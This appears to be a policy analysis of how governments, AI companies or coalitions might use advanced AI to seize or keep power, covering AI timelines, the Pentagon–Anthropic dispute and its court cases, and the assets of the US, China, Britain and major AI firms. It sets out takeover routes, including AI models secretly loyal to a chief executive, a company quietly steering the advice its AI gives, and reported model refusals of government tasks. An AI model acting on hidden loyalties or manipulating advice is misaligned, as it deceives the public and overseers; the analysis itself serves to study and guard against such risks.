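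Secrecy is easier for a state. The US Air Force first flew the F-117 stealth aircraft in 1981 and did not acknowledge it until 1988, although thousands of officials, engineers and airmen knew a great deal about it. A president who wanted a secret machine guard could use the same classification rules, but would have to rely on officials to fund it without asking what it was for. Automation could also reduce the number of officials needed.

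Noticing also doesn't help unless somebody acts. A government might tolerate an AI company that supplied the army, employed voters and lifted the stock market, as Russia tolerated Wagner. If the company could switch its factories to making weapons in a few weeks, the government would have to limit it while everything it did was still legal. In Forethought's story, such an attempt sets off the coup.

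Forethought recommends that once AI becomes good enough at weapons research, neither private companies nor small groups of officials should be allowed to do that research without substantial government oversight. This rule would cover a laboratory long before it had built an army. Inspectors would still have to find out what the AI was working on, and the research could take place entirely inside a data centre.

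### Weapons that need less industry

An actor could avoid most of these physical limits with weapons so small or effective that it needed few factories. The tiny drones in Forethought's scenario are meant to do this. The world made about 16 million drones of all kinds in 2025, according to Denain and Rivière, and production can expand in workshops before anyone builds a large factory. They think 100 million to 200 million a year is achievable by the end of 2030.

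Superhuman research might also produce a weapon that nobody has prepared for. This is the hardest part of the argument to assess, because an analyst can't count the parts of an unknown weapon or say what its production would look like in satellite images. The atomic bomb shows that a decisive new weapon is possible, but also that even a small weapon may need a huge industry. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The project that made it and the Hiroshima bomb employed more than 100,000 people and built whole towns, and Soviet spies learned of it despite the secrecy.

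Even a perfect surprise weapon would only begin a takeover. An attacker might kill or capture a government's leaders, but officers outside the capital could still fight, and the constitution may name successors. If Singh is right about coups, the result would depend on whether those officers thought the attacker had already won. Machines that destroyed one target after another might persuade them. The attacker would then have to collect taxes and keep the electricity on. Tiny drones would be little use for this except as a threat.

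So the argument is strongest for a group that can disable a government with a small force and then take over a state whose officials keep working, and weakest for one that expects to rule a hostile population with machines it built in secret. A group that held the capital might then build the larger force openly, with the state's money.

### When AI might be capable enough

Forecasters disagree by more than a decade about when AI could do any of this. The AI Futures Project expects it soon. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

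Their main evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent speed-up. AI's own contribution would then be:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues say that AI now makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They extended several trends, most of which reach the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

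The starting figure is uncertain. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it judges the difficulty of the test questions, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR called the 80% a guess, and its public report leaves out the evidence that more computing power did not cause the speed-up. The forecasters have also overestimated the pace of progress before. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

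In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo thinks it probably can, and that weaknesses such as slow learning would soon disappear. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that AI research will take off on its own over the next three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. For the end of 2027, he expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, a much simpler task than running an arms factory.

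Patel, the podcaster who hosted their debate, has moved towards Kokotajlo's view. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. His reasoning relies partly on AI's progress in fields such as mathematics, where it can check its own answers. But a machine that has to survive mud, jamming and wear is much harder to check without building it.

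Direct measurements show that AI does a large share of skilled computer work but cannot take over whole jobs. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge the results. OpenAI is aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

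By October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to OpenAI's follow-up report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models. These figures probably overstate the agents' ability somewhat, because researchers are more likely to hand over work they expect an agent to finish.

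Epoch AI instead gave models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the leading models earned 65% of the available marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Because errors add up in long projects, a model that earns 65% of the marks may be much less than 65% as useful as an employee.

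METR warns that such tests are also becoming less useful. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues find that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure. A plotter's strongest model might therefore be more capable than any published score suggests.

None of these tests measures physical work, which would add a delay even if the fastest forecasts were right. If AI surpassed top experts at the start of 2028, converted American car plants could begin making robots in the second half of that year, but most new factories would not open before 2030. Under Erdil's median forecast, the same process would start in 2040. Governments that want to regulate large private robot fleets before anyone can build one may therefore have less than two years, or more than a decade.

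## What states have and what they lack

A national leader who wanted to keep power illegally would have much less to build than a company's chief executive who wanted to take it. The state already has soldiers, police, tax offices and courts, and most people accept its right to use them. But leaders cannot use these assets however they like, and few countries have a leading AI developer.

### Three leaders compared

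This section applies the test to three hypothetical executive takeovers, in which the American president, the general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party and the British prime minister each try to gain lasting personal control of their own country within five years. Britain represents the middle powers. It is rich and has many AI researchers, but its best-known AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company.

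| Asset | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Large but conditional: 1.3 million troops, while most police answer to states and cities | Strong: over 4 million soldiers and police, all under Party control | Moderate: about 300,000, and many police forces with their own chiefs |
| Factories | Moderate: 17% of world manufacturing, but few small drones | Very strong: nearly 30%, with almost the whole robot supply chain | Weak: imports most of its robots and their parts |
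| Money | Very strong: about $7 trillion a year, which Congress has to approve | Very strong: taxes and state-owned banks | Moderate: taxes and borrows easily until investors lose confidence |
| Legitimacy | Strong for the office, weak after a term ends | Probably strong, but hard to measure | Strong while the House of Commons backs the prime minister |
| Access | Strong: AI on classified networks, mostly on companies' terms | Strong: the state owns the main banks, telecoms firms and grid | Mixed: legal authority over networks that often run on American clouds |
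| AI capability | The best in the world, but private firms own it | About three months behind, and short of chips | Good at testing models, but has no leading one of its own |
| Veto holders | Officers, officials, courts, Congress, states, AI companies | Senior Party and army figures, foreign chip suppliers | Cabinet, MPs, courts, American suppliers and their government |
| Bottleneck | People willing to carry out unlawful orders | Subordinates the leader can trust | MPs' support, then AI from abroad |

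China has about three soldiers and police for every 1,000 people, compared with six in the United States and four in Britain. It makes up for this with cameras and several million neighbourhood workers who report trouble to the authorities.

AI that replaced soldiers and officials would help the American president most, because his reliance on them is his main constraint. A British prime minister would still need a foreign supplier's consent to run the AI.

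### Who could stop a president

Suppose an American president ordered the AI systems in every federal department to put his personal instructions ahead of the law. Officers and officials could be the first to resist, by refusing to install the change or act on the systems' output. They swear an oath to the Constitution, and soldiers must disobey clearly unlawful orders. But the president can dismiss generals, and each task that AI takes over leaves fewer people whose refusal would matter.

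Courts could rule the order unlawful, but only if somebody who knew about it sued. Court remedies can also come too late. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside federal agencies. Eight months later a judge found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could have dismissed them again after notifying Congress.

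Congress can refuse to pay for a system, ban a use of it or remove the president. The Democrats who won both chambers in November 2026 will be more willing to use these powers than their predecessors. But a ban needs the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers, and removal needs two-thirds of the Senate. State officials run elections on fixed dates, so a president cannot simply cancel one, but he could do a lot of damage before the next.

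Refusal by people inside the government can work within hours, while a court ruling usually takes weeks or months and an election may be years away. AI would weaken refusal more than it would weaken the other two checks.

### The Pentagon's demand

The company that supplies the AI could also refuse. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use of its Claude models and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and thought that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

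The Pentagon thought that the law and elected leaders should set the limits on military operations, and that a supplier should not add its own. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either treat the company as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

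Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company, even for civilian work. He formally designated it a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed its chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement, but they never reached one.

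### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic filed two challenges on 9 March. A district court in California heard one, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) describes one of the two challenges.

| | District court, California | D.C. Circuit |
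|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that covers national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| First ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2–1 |
| Wider orders | Blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other dealings | Not part of the case |

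In the California case, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo, in which it warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in the contract, and Lin found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in use.

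The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the Pentagon. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court had earlier refused to suspend the designation, weighing possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because it thought the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

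Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Lin's findings don't fully resolve this worry, since a developer that cannot reach a model after delivery may still have trained it to refuse. However, the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and the refusals Lin describes were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude.

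The judges disagreed most about whether a supply-chain risk requires bad intent. The 2018 law refers to someone who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took "manipulate" to mean control skilfully, so the company's motives did not matter. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at people who subvert systems by deception, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). She argued that the majority's reading makes a contractor a security risk for being willing to enforce limits it has openly written into a contract. CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, fears that the government will use the ruling to pressure other suppliers.

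On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The case was still open in November. Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

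### What the Pentagon gained

The Pentagon showed that it could exclude a leading AI company, but it never got Claude without the two restrictions, and even its contract with OpenAI sets some limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had leverage because OpenAI, Google and others were willing to replace Anthropic. If Anthropic had been two years ahead of its competitors, excluding it would have hurt the Pentagon far more.

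Other parts of the government were reluctant to give up Anthropic's best model, Mythos, which is especially good at finding software weaknesses. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it. The penalties did not cripple the company either. Anthropic said they had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but in November it held the largest initial public offering in history.

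Autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance are also the uses of AI that would most help a leader rule without human soldiers and police. One company's refusal could delay such a leader but not stop him if a competitor with similar AI agreed. A coordinated refusal by several companies would be stronger. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they did so as individuals while their employers kept supplying the Pentagon.

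### Powers to compel and powers to stop

Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which dates from 1950. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, from the Congressional Research Service, explains that Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and fill them first. Title III lets him offer loans, subsidies and guaranteed purchases to expand production. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

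It is unclear whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to drop its restrictions. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that the law is ambiguous and that the answer depends on what the government demands. An order to deliver Claude to the Pentagon before other customers would be close to the Act's usual purpose, but an order to retrain Claude would demand a product the company doesn't sell. The government apparently dropped the threat that week, and no court has ruled on it.

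Congress can also limit the Act. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, two Democratic senators objected that lawmakers had not passed it for this purpose. The Act lapsed briefly in late 2025, and most of its powers were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. A bill would extend them for five years but add conditions on the use of Title I, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Even with clear legal power, the government would need the company's engineers to do the work, and they could resign.

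Stopping a model is much easier, because the company only has to switch it off. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreigner could use its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards that kept users from the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day.

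The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A customer sued, but the department lifted the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. By then it had kept the models from most users for 18 days without having to win in court. The department did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, so outsiders could not easily judge whether the danger justified it.

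### The request to pause cryptography research

The government has also relied on requests. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did. According to Digg's December summary of a New York Times report, the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency.

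On 5 December the two companies responded with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said they had promptly told the government about weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models, and they were adding safeguards to stop the models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, arguing that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

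The companies therefore cooperated with the NSA but, at least in public, kept the decision about their research for themselves. The NSA also depended on them to tell it what they had found. It employs many of the country's best codebreakers, but it does not own the models that made the discoveries.

VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models before release. If so, the government has more control over AI companies than its published rules suggest. Secret review can keep a dangerous model off the market, but it could also let a president favour a friendly company in a way that courts and voters would have trouble noticing.

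### China: a loyal army and too few chips

China's army belongs to the Communist Party, not to the state. The Party's leader, Xi Jinping, chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the army and the paramilitary police. Throughout the army, political officers share authority with commanders and watch for disloyalty, so a general who wanted to move troops against the leadership would have to win over or deceive a political officer.

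Xi has already removed one of the main limits on his rule, the two-term limit on the presidency, which the legislature abolished in 2018. AI would matter to him mainly as a way to depend less on the people around him. Of the seven men on the Central Military Commission in late 2022, all but Xi and one other had been dismissed or put under investigation by the end of January 2026. This shows that he can remove almost any general, and perhaps that he trusts few of them.

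The Party's leaders can still threaten one another. In October 1976, a month after Mao Zedong's death, senior figures used the leadership's own guard unit to arrest his widow and three of her allies. A machine guard unit could prevent such an arrest, but only if Xi trusted the people who programmed it.

Chinese companies are in a weaker position than Anthropic. Many have Party committees, and the state holds small stakes with special rights in some. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Jack Ma's treatment showed what can happen to a founder who criticises the authorities. Segal notes that companies' interests do not always match the state's, but the Party is clearly in command and has spent a decade speeding up the flow of civilian technology to the army.

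The Chinese Communist Party cannot order companies to produce chips they don't know how to make. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though it has loosened and tightened the rules several times. The Dutch company ASML cannot sell China the machines that print the most advanced chips. An American official estimated in June 2025 that the Chinese firm Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year.

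In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, by Segal's figures. Relative to population, the gap was about 20 to one:

(75 / 340 million) / (15 / 1.4 billion) ≈ 20

China's shortage of chips has not kept its models far behind, but it limits how many copies can run at once. This matters because AI needs more computing power to monitor or govern more people. Beijing can soften the effect on its own control by giving the police and army first claim on the chips, so the shortage is a bigger obstacle to competing with America than to ruling China.

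### Britain: dependent on foreign AI

A British prime minister with a loyal majority in the House of Commons can change almost any law, so the courts are a weaker check than in the United States. But the same MPs can force a leader out quickly. In 2022 Liz Truss's tax plans sharply raised the government's borrowing costs, her party turned against her, and she left office after 49 days. British soldiers swear allegiance to the monarch, and Parliament must renew the law that governs the armed forces every five years.

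Britain also has emergency powers that might help it seize a data centre. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make regulations to requisition property in a serious emergency, but these lapse unless Parliament approves them within seven days. Seizing the building would not make an American company hand over its model or keep it up to date.

The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 showed how exposed Britain is to American decisions. British users lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a dispute between an American company and the American government. When the department began to make exceptions on 26 June, Anthropic said it could give Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run critical infrastructure. Britain had no comparable model of its own to use instead.

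Britain also depends on American companies for data centres. Its competition authority found in 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the country's cloud market. The armed forces have reduced the risk from this dependence for some of their data by ordering a Google system that runs separately from the public internet. Google would find it hard to switch the system off from outside, but could still withhold repairs and improvements.

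Britain could instead download an open-weight model. Nobody could take it back, and it might be good enough for most government work. But running it for a whole government would take far more chips than the state owns. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public supercomputer when it opened in 2025, has 5,448 AI chips, while a single xAI data centre had about 200,000 that year. Segal doubts that middle powers can become self-sufficient if models keep getting more expensive.

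This dependence could protect the British public from its own leader. A prime minister who wanted to use the best AI against Parliament would need an American supplier to cooperate, and the American government could order the supplier to stop. But an American president who liked the prime minister could tell the supplier to continue.

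## What AI companies and private coalitions have and lack

The AI companies that a prime minister would depend on also lack some of the necessary assets, starting with armed force and legal authority. The comparison of what they do have assumes that a company's leaders try to gain lasting control of the United States within five years, without the president's help. There is no evidence that any of the companies below plans this.

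OpenAI and Anthropic mainly build models. Google also owns data centres and services that billions of people use. Elon Musk's companies combine models with satellites, robots and a media platform.

| Asset | OpenAI or Anthropic | Google | Musk's companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | None beyond security guards | None beyond security guards | None beyond security guards |
| Factories | None | Designs chips, but others make them | Cars, rockets, satellites and a new robot line |
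| Money | Strong, but mostly committed to computing | Very strong, from its own profits | Strong, but much of it is in shares |
| Legitimacy | None as a government | None as a government | None as a government, though Musk has a large following |
| Access | Models in many firms and agencies | Models, search, phones, email and cloud | Satellite links, rocket launches, X and models |
| AI capability | Among the best | Among the best | Strong, but seldom in the lead |
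| Veto holders | Cloud hosts, investors, staff, government | Chip makers, staff, courts, government | Chip and magnet suppliers, Tesla's shareholders, government |
| Bottleneck | Force, then computing | Force | Force, until its robots can do more |

### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic own their models but rent most of the computers that run them. Anthropic's dependence is better documented because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts all its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, about 12 years of revenue at the present rate. Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment and can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes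 clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its investors and competitors. Anthropic has promised Amazon more than $100 billion over ten years, and Amazon is investing up to $25 billion in return, on top of an earlier $8 billion (*Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, 2026). Google holds about 14% of Anthropic, and a contract caps its stake at 15%, according to Fortune (2026). Business partners like these mostly hold non-voting shares, which give them no power to direct Anthropic, but they could refuse to run its models.

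A refusal would sometimes hurt the supplier too. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is worth $15 billion a year, and SpaceX's 2025 revenue was $18.67 billion, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX could rent the chips to somebody else, but few customers are that large. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. That would weaken the cloud hosts' veto, though Anthropic would still need chips and electricity.

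No single person has formal control of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees sided with them. These rules determine who runs the company, but they don't show whether one executive could secretly change a model during training.

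A company's employees can have more power than its board. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Employees could also use such a threat against a leader, but it will become weaker as AI takes over more of their work.

The American government can act faster than investors or cloud hosts, as the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 showed. According to S&P Global (2026), a department official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that when the department first relaxed the order, it wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on standards and releases for these models.

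### Google

Google depends on fewer outsiders than OpenAI or Anthropic do. It designs its own AI chips, owns many of the data centres they run in, and pays for both mainly with profits from advertising. It still needs firms such as TSMC to make the chips. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the shareholder votes, so other shareholders cannot replace the board without them.

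Google could also do great harm by withdrawing its services. Segal warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing or models in a dispute over taxes or content. The United States is in a much stronger position because Google's headquarters, many of its data centres and most of its senior staff are there.

But American courts have been slow to restrain Google. The Justice Department sued it over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. Even then, he let Google keep its Chrome browser. The case took almost five years, which is the whole period this test covers, so competition law would be a poor defence against a company that moved quickly.

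In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a military project that was using its AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire in response. In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons, and in 2026 it accepted classified work with almost no veto over how the Pentagon uses its models. Employees seem to have lost influence, but anyone with a secret plan would still have to hide it from a workforce of about 190,000.

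### Elon Musk's companies

Musk's companies come closest to owning the physical assets. When SpaceX bought xAI, it also acquired the social network X, which xAI had bought in March 2025. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) covers rockets, Starlink, a government satellite network called Starshield, the Grok models, X and the Colossus data centres. Tesla, which makes the Optimus robots, is still a separate company.

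Musk has about 85% of the votes at SpaceX. Only holders of a special class of shares can dismiss him, and he controls that class (Fortune, 2026). At Tesla he has only about 20% of the votes. A merger with SpaceX would need the support of more than half of all Tesla shares, so unvoted shares would count against it (Chittum, *The biggest hurdle to a SpaceX merger with Tesla isn’t Elon Musk*, 2026). Tesla's chair said on 3 December that the merger talks were progressing but had not yet produced an agreement (Modern Robotics & A.I., *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting*, 2026).

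The terms of a merger would decide who could overrule Musk. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, estimates that he would have about 74% of the votes if SpaceX's ten-vote shares carried over to the merged company. If every share had one vote, he would have far fewer. Using the 42% economic stake in SpaceX that Fortune reported before its share sale, and the two companies' values in late November, his share would be:

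(0.42 × $1.75 trillion + 0.20 × $1.55 trillion) / $3.3 trillion ≈ 32%

The other shareholders could outvote him at 32% if they agreed, but at 74% he would have the same near-absolute control over the robots as he has over the satellites.

The merged company would still lack important hardware, including large numbers of Optimus robots. Tesla and SpaceX aim to begin volume production at Terafab, their joint chip-making project, in 2028, according to the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. Musk has missed many such targets, and the group will depend on outside chip makers until Terafab works.

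Governments also have more ways to put pressure on an owner with many businesses. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X for defying its orders and froze Starlink's bank accounts in the country to collect X's fines. X gave in after about five weeks. In the United States, SpaceX has told investors that government customers might cancel their contracts, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026).

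### Cotra's argument: power without an army

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra describes how a company might become powerful without acquiring any of the missing force. Her essay *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, compares AI to cars: once criminals have cars, the police need them too. The argument has five steps:

1. AI creates threats that people cannot handle alone, such as a flood of newly discovered software weaknesses, subtle market fraud or drones that can hunt down anyone.
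2. Police, auditors and armies come to rely on AI to counter them.
3. AI begins to speed up AI research, so a lead of a few months becomes a very large gap in capability.
4. Nobody else's AI is good enough to defend against the leading company's AI.
5. Everyone has to rely on the leader's AI for protection, including protection against the leader.

The company could then sell its AI to the government while keeping the AI loyal to the company's chief executive. The state would supply the soldiers and legal authority, so the company would not need its own. Or the company could keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

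The first two steps are already partly true, since software developers use AI to find and repair weaknesses that others could find with AI. The fourth is much more doubtful, because defenders don't always need to match an attacker's AI. They can disconnect a power station from the internet, require two officers to approve an order, or arrest the chief executive. These defences may not be enough against vastly superior AI, but they mean that having more capable AI doesn't automatically give an attacker a corresponding advantage in power.

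A company can also threaten to withdraw services that others depend on, which is a cruder kind of power than command. If it threatened to stop protecting the banks, the government would have a strong reason to seize its offices and data centres. The threat would be more convincing if officials feared that the AI could retaliate or that nobody else could run it. The company might gain more by quietly influencing the advice its AI gave than by making demands.

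### How close the leading companies are

Cotra says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Customers' behaviour supports this. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz thinks it struggled relative to OpenAI, partly because users found its models less impressive. The Pentagon also found other companies' models good enough to replace Anthropic's for most of its classified work.

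But evidence from public models cannot rule out a larger lead inside a company or show what happens once research speeds up. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and its rival follows the same path. If AI doesn't accelerate research, the gap equals three months of ordinary progress. At the speed-up of about 1.7 times that Lifland and colleagues estimate for today, it equals five months. At a tenfold speed-up, it would equal 30 months, close to the difference between the models of spring 2024 and those of late 2026.

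In this example, though, the rival still reaches the leader's old position after three months. The leader could do a lot of hacking or planning in that time, but it could not build a factory. To build hardware before anyone could respond, it would have to lengthen its lead. Forethought suggests it might do this by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them. A leader whose research advances sped up further research might also pull away if its rivals were short of computing power.

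Cotra's argument is therefore weak as a description of late 2026 but much stronger for a period of very fast progress. It would also be weaker if several companies reached that period at the same time, but she doesn't recommend trying to arrange this. A closer race would leave companies less time to make their AI safe, and nobody could keep their progress exactly equal.

### Her two remedies

Cotra's first proposal would require AI companies to sell access to any model they use internally. The government and rival companies could then use the leader's best model, though they would still be renting it. A company with more chips could also run far more copies than its customers could afford.

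Selling a model that is very good at hacking or weapons design might be dangerous in itself. Forethought expects companies to withhold such abilities from the public for safety reasons. A narrower rule could require companies to give vetted organisations access, much as the Commerce Department allowed Mythos 5 to return first to a list of approved users in June 2026. This would limit misuse, but whoever wrote the list would decide who could defend themselves.

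Her second proposal would require companies to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. This addresses secret loyalty more directly, but a law-abiding model still has to decide what the law is. Forethought asks what an AI should do in a constitutional crisis, when a court and a president disagree about whether an order is legal.

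Both rules need a third party to check compliance. An inspector would have to know which models a company uses internally and who can change their training. Otherwise a company could sell its second-best model and claim it has nothing better.

### What coalitions gain by pooling assets

A private coalition might fill gaps that no single company could. One partner could supply the models, another the factories, and others the money or government contacts. Companies already combine assets like this for ordinary business reasons:

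| Commercial arrangement | What the partners contribute | Who could hold it up |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anduril, December 2024 | AI models; anti-drone systems and military customers | The Pentagon, as the buyer |
| Stargate, January 2025 | OpenAI's models and management; money from SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund; Oracle's data centres | Lenders, power companies |
| Stargate UAE, May 2025 | OpenAI's models; a site built by the Emirati company G42; Nvidia's chips | The US government, through export licences |
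| Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic | Anthropic's models; money, chips and data centres | Amazon or Google |

These deals cover almost every asset except force and legitimacy. The defence company Anduril, for instance, makes weapons but sells them to armed forces and cannot order soldiers to use them. Adding more companies to such a group would bring it more money and machines, but not a right to govern.

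### Why coalitions come apart

Coalition partners first have to agree on who is in charge. In January 2025, Stargate's founders, including OpenAI and SoftBank, announced that they would invest up to $500 billion over four years. Six months later, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two companies were still arguing over basic terms, including where to build. They later announced several sites, so partners can get past a dispute like this. But Stargate was a lawful business, and its partners had contracts and courts to help them.

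Sharing a leader doesn't remove the need for companies to bargain with each other. Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, yet directors still have to negotiate how many SpaceX shares each Tesla share is worth. According to Parekh, someone close to the talks told the Financial Times that there was more friction than people assume.

Economists use the Shapley value to estimate each partner's bargaining power. They list every order in which the partners could join and count how often each one's arrival makes the plan possible. If a plan needs a model developer, a manufacturer and somebody with government ties, each has one-third of the bargaining power, even if one has contributed far more than the others.

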